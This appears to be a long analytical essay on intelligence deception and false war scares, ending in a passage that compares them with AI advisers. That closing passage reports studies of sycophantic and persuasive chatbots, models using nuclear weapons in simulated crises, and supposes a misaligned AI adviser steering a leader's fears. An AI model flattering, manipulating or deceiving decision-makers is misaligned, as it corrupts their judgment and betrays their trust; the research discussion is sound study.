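Heuer grants that an analyst who has never thought about deception may notice something useful once he does. Further alertness tends to make him doubt all his evidence, and the less he trusts the evidence, the more he has to rely on what he already believed. If nobody is deceiving him, he may imagine that somebody is. If somebody is deceiving him with a story that matches his expectations, he will search his files for false reports and pick out the true ones because they don't fit, while the planted reports look sound to him. Heuer compares the analyst to a magician's audience, whose alertness helps the magician control where they look.

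Suspecting only unwelcome reports can make an officer too sure of what he already believes. Suppose he is 80% sure of something and receives four reports, two for it and two against it, each of which ought to change his odds by a factor of four. They cancel out, so he should still be 80% sure. If he accepts the two favorable reports in full but suspects the other two and lets each divide his odds by only 1.5, he ends up about 97% sure. If he had distrusted all four equally, he would have stayed at 80%.

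Heuer inferred his warning from psychology, and he cites no experiment comparing analysts told to be alert to deception with analysts who weren't. But the Army analysts who dismissed contrary reports as planted behaved much as he would expect. So did Foreign Armies East in June 1944, when it mistook the real preparations in Belorussia for a deception.

Deception is also an attractive explanation. People tend to see other governments as more unified and purposeful than they are, so they look for a plan where there may have been only a blunder or a misunderstood order. Blaming a devious enemy is satisfying, and colleagues may admire the analyst who sees through him. Once an analyst assumes deception, he can make almost any evidence fit. Heuer says this problem plagued the CIA when it tried to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence, was genuine.

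Israel's suspicion of President Sadat in November 1977 may be another example. Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was sincere, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty sixteen months later. But he had surprised the Israelis in 1973, so they could easily imagine another trick. That memory probably made Israeli intelligence officers less accurate in 1977.

Ben-Zvi studied the surprises at Pearl Harbor, in Barbarossa, in China's intervention in the Korean War, in its 1962 attack on India and in the 1973 attack on Israel. He advised giving more weight to specific signs of an attack. Heuer thought this advice might well be right in general. But it would also produce more false alarms, and in any single case nobody can know beforehand whether to revise an estimate or stick to it.

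An army masses troops on a border whether it is planning an exercise, a bluff or an invasion, so taking every concentration of troops more seriously will mostly produce more alerts. Evidence that would be unlikely in an exercise deserves more attention. Heuer calls such evidence diagnostic because it helps to separate one explanation from another.

### Comparing explanations side by side

Heuer wanted analysts to keep deception open as a possibility until they had searched for it systematically. In a passage quoted by McPherson (2010) in *Deception Recognition*, he complains that they often reject the possibility because they see no evidence of it, although a good deception would leave very little. His approach differs from general suspicion because the analyst treats deception as one explanation among several and asks what he would expect to see if it were true.

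An analyst can sensibly start by writing down the assumptions his forecast depends on and when somebody last checked them. The Israelis who relied on the Conception in 1973 would then have had to ask whether Sadat was still waiting for bombers before going to war.

The next step is to list the possible explanations, which people do badly. Heuer cites an experiment in which specialists used a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system. When the experimenters removed parts, the specialists failed to notice gaps that should have been easy to spot, and their judgements suffered. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they would see if the enemy were planning a particular attack, how likely they would be to see it, and what it means if they haven't seen it.

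Heuer later turned this advice into a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then takes each piece of evidence in turn and marks how well it fits each hypothesis. This shows which evidence helps distinguish between the hypotheses and which fits all of them equally well.

Here is a simplified version for a German intelligence officer in late May 1944. The evidence is real, but the percentages are invented guesses at how likely he would have been to see each piece of evidence under each hypothesis.

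| Evidence | Main landing at the Pas-de-Calais | Main landing in Normandy, no deception | Main landing in Normandy, with a deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report a large army in south-east England | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Nearly all the landing craft seen are at Portsmouth or further west | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| The Allies bomb the whole coast from Cherbourg to Ostend | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Suppose geography has made the officer 80% sure of the Pas-de-Calais, and he splits the other 20% equally between the two Normandy columns. He multiplies each starting figure by the three percentages below it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. He ends up with about 70% for the Pas-de-Calais, 4% for Normandy without a deception and 26% for Normandy with one.

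If he forgets the last column and puts the whole 20% on Normandy without a deception, he ends up 90% sure of the Pas-de-Calais and gives Normandy only 10%. Including the possibility of a deception triples his estimate for Normandy to 30%. Most of the difference comes from the agents' reports, which are strong evidence against an undisguised landing in Normandy but are just as likely if the Allies are running a deception as if the army is real.

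The Pas-de-Calais would still have been his best guess. But the table would have shown him that only the shipping counted against it, so his most useful step would have been to send aircraft over the harbours where the south-eastern army would have to embark. The Germans had few aircraft that could reach those harbours, and the crews would have had to tell real landing craft from dummies.

Heuer's method tells the analyst to count the evidence against each hypothesis and prefer the one with the least, rather than use percentages like these. If a figure below 50% counts as evidence against, then the Pas-de-Calais has one piece of evidence against it, Normandy without a deception has two, and Normandy with a deception has none. The count gives the right answer, but for a poor reason. A clever enemy could have arranged almost any evidence, so there will seldom be much against the hypothesis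 that he is deceiving you. An analyst who only counts contradictions may therefore find deceptions everywhere, which is the mistake Heuer warned about. The calculation with percentages avoids this by starting from how likely a deception was before considering the evidence.

### How well the method works in tests

Cheikes and colleagues taught the method to half of their participants. It seemed to help people who had never worked as analysts a great deal. The correlation between their earlier confidence and their later scores was 0.77 without the method and 0.19 with it. The method made no reliable difference for former and current analysts, who had less to gain because they were less biased to begin with.

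These results come from very small groups, with only five inexperienced people working without the method and seven with it. The people without it scored all the evidence at the end, while the others scored it as they read, so the timing might explain some of the difference.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) asked 50 British intelligence analysts to work out which of four tribes a prisoner belonged to. Half of the analysts had just had a half-day course in the method. They all knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, were in each tribe. The right answer was the most likely tribe, with a probability of 46%, and the next most likely had 31%.

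| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Relied only on evidence against each tribe, as the method requires | 20% | 0% |

The method does not cover starting probabilities, which probably explains why so few of the trained analysts used the population figures. Most of them also ignored its central rule and counted evidence both for and against each hypothesis, with some justification. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), which reports on the same 50 people, illustrates the problem with the rule. Suppose one hypothesis has four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against it, while another has almost no evidence for it and one weak piece against it. The rule favors the second hypothesis because the evidence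 against it is weaker.

Mandel and colleagues found that the trained analysts were much better than the untrained ones at telling which facts were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. But their answers were no more accurate. Their probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the untrained analysts' by 21, a difference that could easily be chance.

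The puzzle left the method's value against deception untested, because the instructions said that the prisoner had taken a truth serum and the analysts did not have to worry about lies. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do worse on real problems, which are messier. They may be right, but in the Normandy example the officer gained most by adding a hypothesis he might have left out. The puzzle could not show that benefit, because it gave the analysts a complete list of tribes.

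Another British experiment tested the version that the Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario based on a real intelligence case. It found no significant effect on confirmation bias either. When participants judged whether information was credible, the possibility that somebody was being deceptive or dishonest influenced them most. People evidently think about deception without a table to remind them, but they may not suspect the right reports.

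The method remains popular. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, recommends it to soldiers along with similar techniques. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models come up with hypotheses about future events, lists it as a technique that guards against confirmation bias. The experiments on people only weakly support the claim that it does.

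Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic. The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to 154% without training and 177% with it. Adjusting each person's figures to total 100% and then averaging all 50 people's answers reduced the error by 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out individual errors, and averaging just two or three people's answers achieved most of the gain. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If a whole staff has read the same planted reports, averaging its estimates will preserve the mistake and may make it look like a consensus.

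### Checking through separate channels

R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, pointed out that a counterfeit is much easier to catch when people examine it in several ways at once. A forged banknote may look right but be printed on the wrong paper. Likewise, a fictitious army may have convincing radio traffic but no food deliveries.

If each check has a 30% chance of exposing a fake, three checks together have a 66% chance, but only if they are truly independent. MI5 controlled Germany's agents in Britain, so comparing one agent's reports with another's was almost useless. Photographs of the harbours were more useful because the deceivers could not fake them just by writing a report.

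Heuer gives two reasons why analysts tend to neglect this. First, they are more confident in a conclusion from a few reports that all agree than in one from many reports that include some contradictions. Real evidence is usually inconsistent, but a deceiver who controls most of the channels can make the reports agree. Second, analysts tend to decide whether a source is reliable and then forget their doubts. If a conclusion needs three sources to be right, and each is right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is only 51%, but an analyst who has accepted all three may treat the conclusion as certain.

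He also found that more information generally makes analysts more confident but not more accurate, because they fit it into the view they already hold. More reports from Garbo would not have helped the Germans, but a few more photographs might have.

In the collection by Daniel and colleagues, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin suggested a different approach, because he thought each strategic deception was too unusual for statistics to predict. He wanted people who are good at imagining what others are thinking to read the evidence as a story and judge whether it is coherent and believable. Such people might well guess an enemy's purpose better than someone using a statistical table. But the deceiver is also trying to produce a coherent story, and he has the advantage of writing it. It would be safer to have these people suggest hypotheses, and then look for evidence that could prove the best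 story wrong.

### Devil's advocates and counterdeception staffs

An organisation can also give somebody the job of disagreeing. Heuer recommends having a devil's advocate examine possible deceptions, because people find it very hard to see familiar evidence in a new way.

A summary in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* cites 2001 work by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, who found that a devil's advocate does not necessarily make a group reconsider its assumptions and can make it more confident in the view it already preferred. Perhaps people feel they have heard the other side once somebody has acted it out. The summary concludes that sincere disagreement works better.

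Israel's experience gives this some support. Military intelligence had kept a devil's advocate unit for decades when Hamas attacked in October 2023, but neither the unit nor the army's red teams prevented the surprise. One failure doesn't prove that the unit was useless, since it may have corrected other mistakes that never became public. The sergeant who warned that Hamas was rehearsing its attack dissented sincerely but had no effect, so sincere dissent is not enough unless somebody with authority has to answer it.

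Heuer's other suggestion was a separate counterdeception staff. In 1981, American intelligence agencies had people who watched for hostile agents, but they worked in the departments that collected secrets, and nobody among the analysts had the same responsibility. Heuer thought a staff would be most useful on questions too large for one person, such as whether the Soviet Union was deceiving the United States about its missiles during arms control talks. A single analyst could hardly be expected to make the best case for both answers. He did not want the staff to become an elite, or a permanent devil's advocate whom everyone could learn to ignore.

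The idea of organising to detect deception was not new, and it has been slow to catch on. In *On Countering Strategic Deception*, Harris (1973) found nothing in the public record to confirm that the United States had any organised ability to detect foreign deceptions, though he warned that the record was murky. In 2010, McPherson was still arguing for specially trained cells to do this work. He observed that American doctrine requires trained planners for deceiving an enemy, but he assumed that few if any people had the job of detecting an enemy's deceptions. He wanted the cells to study the enemy's culture as well as their own biases.

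None of these writers offers a test of such a staff. The best wartime argument for having one may be MI5's central check on its own case officers. But people whose job is to watch for deception would probably overestimate the chance of it, as Heuer expects of officers who watch for attacks. Before acting on their warnings, a leader would want to know how many of their earlier warnings were right.

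## False reports that moved leaders to act on a fear

Most of the famous deceptions persuaded an enemy to wait or to spread out his forces, as when the Fifteenth Army stayed near Calais and Israel delayed calling up its reserves in 1973. Frightening an enemy into moving is harder to control, as Wavell learned when his Camilla deception sent the Italians the wrong way. But someone who wanted to provoke a war would have to make a government act. The closest precedents are false reports that reached a government already afraid of what they described. In the three most important cases, the report came from a secret informant, an ally or the government's own officials, all of whom the government had more reason to trust than an enemy.

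### The Dutch war scare of January 1939

In late January 1939, secret reports reached London that Germany would invade the Netherlands in February and use Dutch airfields to bomb Britain. Germany had no such plan. The reports apparently came from German opponents of Hitler, who wanted to frighten Britain into resisting him. The person usually suspected is Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service.

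The idea of such an attack was already in the British press. On 11 January, *Holland's Fears* (1939), an article in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that the London weekly The Spectator thought a German attack through the Netherlands increasingly likely. The French and German armies faced each other from behind fortified lines, and Belgium had fortified its border too, so the Netherlands looked like the way round. An attack by that route mainly threatened France. Whoever planted the secret reports added the airfields, which made it a threat to British cities, and British ministers were very afraid of bombing.

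The ministers decided that Britain would have to fight if Germany attacked the Netherlands, and agreed to detailed military talks with France. On 6 February Chamberlain told Parliament that Britain would immediately help France if anyone threatened French vital interests. Later that month the government agreed to equip an army to fight on the continent, a commitment it had been trying to avoid.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. France had lost its Czech ally at Munich the previous autumn and was pressing Britain to promise troops. In March Hitler occupied Prague, which would have strengthened the French case even without the scare. The false reports may have brought the change forward by only a month or two. They were less misleading than most deceptions, because Germany did invade the Netherlands in May 1940.

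The French doubted that Germany was about to attack in the west, according to *What's the Context?* (2019), a British government history of the guarantee to Poland. London had passed the January warning on to Washington and was embarrassed when no attack came. In late March, secret reports indicated that Hitler planned to move against Poland. These were closer to the truth, but the British treated them with caution because of the earlier mistake. They still guaranteed Poland on 31 March. If Canaris was behind the January warning, he had got the policy he wanted.

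### The Soviet warning to Egypt in May 1967

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing ten to thirteen brigades to attack Syria. The report was untrue, but Parker (1992), in *The June War*, explains why it was easy to believe. Palestinian groups were raiding Israel from Syria, and Israeli leaders had publicly threatened to retaliate if the raids continued. Western correspondents in Israel also expected an attack on Syria sooner or later. The warning concerned an ally that Egypt had promised to help under a defence pact signed the previous November.

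The next day, Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, who commanded the Egyptian forces, ordered them to mobilise. His order, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai*, cited "reliable reports" of huge Israeli concentrations on the Syrian border. He also sent his chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, to Damascus. Fawzi came back on 15 May and reported that he had found no sign of the Israeli troops. The Syrians were not on the alert he would have expected if they thought an attack was coming.

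Amer showed no reaction. Fawzi later wrote that this was when he began to suspect that the Israeli troops were not the only or main reason for the mobilisation. Yet the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that on 16 May the commander of the United Nations force on the border received a letter in which Fawzi explained that Egyptian troops were in Sinai in case Israel attacked an Arab country, and asked him to withdraw his men from their observation posts. Within about a week Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, knowing that Israel would regard this as grounds for war. Israel attacked on 5 June.

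Parker, who was serving at the American embassy in Cairo at the time, points out that on 15 or 16 May Egypt could easily have backed out by announcing that its troops had deterred Israel. Either Nasser and Amer wanted a confrontation and the report gave them an excuse, or they believed the report at first and then went further than they had intended because their early moves were applauded. Nasser's speeches support both readings. On 22 May he told air force officers that there had been no plan before 13 May, but four days later he told trade unionists that he had been waiting for the right time to carry one out.

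In either case fear explains only the first move. Nasser put the chance of war at between 50% and 100% when he closed the strait, so he must have thought his army could cope. Egypt's director of operations had reported in December 1966 that the country could not face Israel while a third of its forces were in Yemen, but Amer had apparently done nothing about it. Overconfidence in the army probably did more to cause the war than the false warning did.

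Moscow's motive is still in dispute. Soviet officials told Parker in 1990 that their intelligence system did contain a report of Israeli troop concentrations. They said that nobody had evaluated it properly, and that senior people believed it because it fitted what they already thought of Israel and passed it on as a friendly gesture. Some writers think the Soviets exaggerated an old Israeli contingency plan so that Egypt would make a show of force and deter an attack. Or the Syrians may have invented the story and fooled Moscow.

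Ginor (2003), in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, argues that Soviet leaders planned the warning to draw Egypt into provoking an Israeli strike, which would give Soviet forces a reason to intervene. A CIA report from June 1967 lends a little support to the idea of a plot. It quotes a Soviet official who said Moscow had wanted to create another trouble spot for the United States besides Vietnam. But he was only a "medium-level" official, and Parker doubts he would have known.

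According to minutes quoted in the Wilson Center's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, urged restraint. On 26 May he told an Egyptian delegation that Egypt had already won politically and militarily, and that "what you achieved is enough". This is weaker evidence against a plot than it looks, because the plan Ginor describes also needed Israel to shoot first. The better objection to her theory is that the Soviet Union had invested heavily in Egypt but did not intervene to save the Egyptian army. An honest mistake seems more likely. In that case, the Soviets believed a false report that confirmed their own preconceptions, then passed it to Egypt.

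### The invasion scares of 1916

A false report can also frighten the side that spread it. In August 1916 Captain Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, fed the Germans a false report of a British landing in Belgium. The Germans had good reason to fear for their submarine bases on the Belgian coast. By the usual account they moved troops there, and other British officers, who had not been told of Hall's scheme because it was secret, mistook the movement for preparations to invade England. The story is hard to check, and some of the troops might have been moving for other reasons.

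Halliday Sutherland, a doctor with the Royal Marines, described an invasion alarm that arose without a deceiver. In *The invasion of England*, a reprinted passage from his memoirs, Sutherland (2016) recalls that in 1916 the marines at Deal, in Kent, received orders to hold the coast at all costs. They were told the enemy would land between North Foreland and Dover, wearing British uniform and speaking English. The marines spent two nights on alert, and three elderly volunteers died of pneumonia after a night in the cold. Sutherland never mentions Hall, and the weather he describes doesn't sound like August, so this was probably a different scare.

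The false alarm ended because the marines' office in London telephoned to ask why some routine reports were late. The office asked the Admiralty about the invasion, the Admiralty asked the War Office, and after two hours the War Office found its original message, which warned of enemy spies in British uniform. Someone had dropped the word "spies" in transmission, and the army staff had added the bombardment and the invasion force to the report themselves.

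### RYAN

The KGB's RYAN programme, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, shows how an intelligence service can increase its leaders' fear without an enemy deceiving it. The main American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015.

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of an attack. In February 1983 it told stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Moscow later asked the London station to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

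None of the London officers working on this believed an attack was near, but they sent what Moscow wanted. In March 1984 they forwarded a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". Moscow praised them for a report on a local campaign for blood donors. The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' worry led to more reports, which worried them further.

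Suppose an analyst in Moscow thinks there is a 1% chance that an attack is coming. Hospitals need blood in peacetime too, so a report of a blood drive should leave his estimate at about 1%. If he instead treats each report as slightly suspicious and multiplies his odds by 1.05, fifty reports will raise his estimate to about 10%. Moscow had asked for regular reports that nothing had happened, which would have corrected this, but London often failed to send them.

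The KGB also had a computer model, which the board says went into use in 1979. About 200 people supplied it with data on some 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

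The score measured strength, but the danger line depended on KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. A few good years for the American economy could therefore bring the Soviet Union closer to the line even if nobody in Washington wanted a war. The board suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because most of them had trained as engineers, but it could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. It found no military plans tied to the model.

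### How close the fear came to action

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviets flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions and moved some nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. They kept most of their other aircraft in East Germany and Poland on the ground, probably to have them ready for combat. The board concluded that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it found the depth of their worry "difficult to gauge", and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations on a hair trigger. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for twelve years for the review's release, was less cautious and announced that the review showed the war scare was real.

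Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disagrees, drawing mainly on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records. He finds that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The KGB did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, when anyone who thought it was cover for an attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert.

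Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Miles's evidence has gaps too, since the KGB's archives remain largely closed and many of his witnesses were former Soviet officials speaking long afterwards. But he has the better case about that week in November, because the board's most vivid examples of the reporting cycle date from the following March and cannot explain what the Soviets did during the exercise.

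The board is more convincing about the general fear. Miles himself describes the Soviet commanders of the 1980s as haunted by the German attack of 1941 and very worried about new American missiles. But he also quotes Andropov telling the East German security chief in July 1981, two months after the alarming speech to his own officers, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov may have exaggerated the danger to make the KGB work harder. If so, his officers' reports would have seemed to the leadership to confirm a danger he only half believed in.

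No foreign government seems to have set out to create this fear, but the Americans may have added to it by accident. The board quotes the FBI as noting that some of the material American agencies gave to double agents could have suggested that the United States intended to strike first.

### What moved the leaders and what stopped them

A false report seems to move a government most easily when the first step looks low-risk and defensive. British ministers could agree to talk to the French, and Nasser could send troops to the border, without deciding to go to war. The danger in Egypt came from the later steps, when Nasser had a public triumph to protect and too much faith in his army.

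It also matters whether a warning names a date, because it can then be disproved when the date passes. The reports about the Netherlands named February, so by March the British knew the reports had been wrong. RYAN had no date, so a month without an attack didn't rule out one the next month. The board thinks the fear faded in late 1984 partly because no attack had come for so long, and partly because some of the people most convinced of it had gone. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, died that December, and the chief of the general staff had lost his post a few months earlier.

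Checking the report stopped the alarm at Deal because everyone there was acting only on the message. Fawzi's check in Damascus was at least as good, but it changed nothing, presumably because Amer had other reasons for wanting his army in Sinai. How a leader responds to a check that finds no threat may be the best evidence of whether he was ever acting on the fear.

In 1983 the Soviets had sources that did not depend on their stations' guesses. Miles reports that an East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war, and that Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. The Americans helped by not raising their own alert in response to the Soviet one, on the advice of Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe.

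The board thought the American officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". It wanted intelligence estimates to give each possible explanation two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. This is good advice for a government deciding whether to cancel an exercise, but more dangerous for one that fears a nuclear first strike, because the harm from ignoring a real attack is so great that even a 1% chance seems to justify getting ready to fire first. The other side may see those preparations and make the same calculation.

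## An AI adviser that feeds a leader's fears: where the wartime comparison holds and fails

The KGB officers in London who cabled Moscow about blood donors did not think an attack was near, but they knew what their superiors wanted to read. An AI adviser could similarly tell a head of government what they want to hear because its training rewarded agreement. A misaligned one might also do so to push the leader towards a particular decision. The experiments closest to either case involve ordinary people, most of them paid to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes.

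### Chatbots that agree with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. Over three rounds, people stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds a chatbot supplied another set of numbers. The results depended heavily on how it chose them:

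| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. It misled them with genuine examples of the rule, much as an adviser could mislead a leader by choosing which true reports to show him first. Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that this would mislead a perfectly rational person who assumed the examples were a fair sample. He would count each one as new evidence for his guess, even though his guess had determined which examples he saw.

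The puzzle was abstract and the stakes were low. About 16% of the people who saw random numbers never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the confidence figures are less reliable than the success rates.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose a topic people cared about more. They had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version afterwards rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those whose chatbot did not flatter them. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the chatbot more. When another 804 people read about a hypothetical dispute, the effect on judgments of who was right was twice as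 large. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* under the same title, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

The evidence on politics is less clear. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The researchers recorded people's views and certainty before randomly assigning them to a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). They concluded that sycophantic AI could create "echo chambers" that make people more extreme and overconfident (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). But attitudes shifted only with chatbots the researchers had made explicitly agreeable or disagreeable, and not with standard models.

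The best evidence against the worry that an AI adviser will feed a leader's fears comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, then decided. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

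When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap between arguments for and against people's leanings doubled to 59 points, but people's choices ended up about as far apart as if they had not used a chatbot. Although sycophancy moved people towards their first idea, useful information moved them away from it at least as much.

This may also explain why the number puzzle had such different results from the 30 tasks. In the puzzle, the chatbot supplied all the new evidence and little else. In the 30 tasks, people already had a full description of the problem, and the chatbot also gave them facts and counterarguments. If so, sycophancy does the most harm when a single system controls what the user sees.

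### Chatbots that change people's minds

Chatbots can also persuade people of things they did not believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. That experiment used a model without its safeguards, but a standard model was about as persuasive.

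After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, the people the AI had misled believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. Telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. But a leader misled by an AI adviser would not get a correction unless somebody else noticed the false claims.

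Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, but other experiments included people who disagreed with the chatbot from the start. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, at arguing for British policies. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

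The main reason seems to be the amount of information the AI gives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Models told to give facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, and did better than those told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so some of their claims were false. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

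### Whether an AI system needs an existing belief

Wartime deceivers preferred to confirm existing beliefs partly because creating a new one took more reports, and each report took effort and risked exposing the agent who sent it. Both the effort and the risk are much lower for a chatbot. In the contest with the debaters, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them.

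So AI systems probably depend less on what people already believe than Garbo did. A confirming story would still be easier for them, but the extra work of a new one would hardly matter. But the average shift in these experiments was around 10 points, far less than it would take to move somebody from 5% sure to 90% sure. A leader with a competent staff would also know that 25 claims from one chatbot are not 25 independent reports. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people with stronger initial beliefs reported that the AI influenced them less.

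An existing belief may matter more for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Of eight strategies, giving information changed opinions most but was the least effective at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had.

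This is the closest result in the AI experiments to Magruder's principle, but it concerns the link between belief and decision. Someone who wanted a leader to act would do better to start from a fear he already had, even if a chatbot could give him a new one. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, though, and signing a petition one already agrees with takes little effort and is nothing like ordering an attack.

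Fear may lead people to act on a danger even when they don't think it has become more likely. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write scenarios about distant policy risks. Compared with a placebo, this made the risks feel about 0.8 standard deviations closer, but changed attitudes by at most about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. If a leader reacts to how close a danger feels, an AI adviser could increase the leader's fear without misstating the danger's probability, and checking its forecasts would not reveal the problem.

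### Models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with one.

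These results are alarming, but they are little evidence of how models would behave as advisers. The models were players trying to beat a rival on a territory score, and they had no human leader to persuade. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. A model that readily uses nuclear weapons in a game might give a real leader cautious advice, and a misaligned adviser might play the game calmly.

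*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an adviser's role by asking eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state. Across 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22% of answers. The researchers then added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Three models became 4 to 8 percentage points more likely to recommend a nuclear threat or strike, while the other five did not change significantly.

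Telling a model about a fear therefore modestly changed some of its recommendations. The change was not necessarily sycophancy, because a threat to a state's survival is a reason to consider stronger measures. No leader read the answers, so the study cannot show whether they would have influenced anyone. Both studies also used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Where the wartime comparison holds

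An AI adviser would know much more about its target than the British knew about Hitler, whose reasons Ultra seldom revealed. A leader who talks to an adviser every day explains his reasons, and his questions show what worries him.

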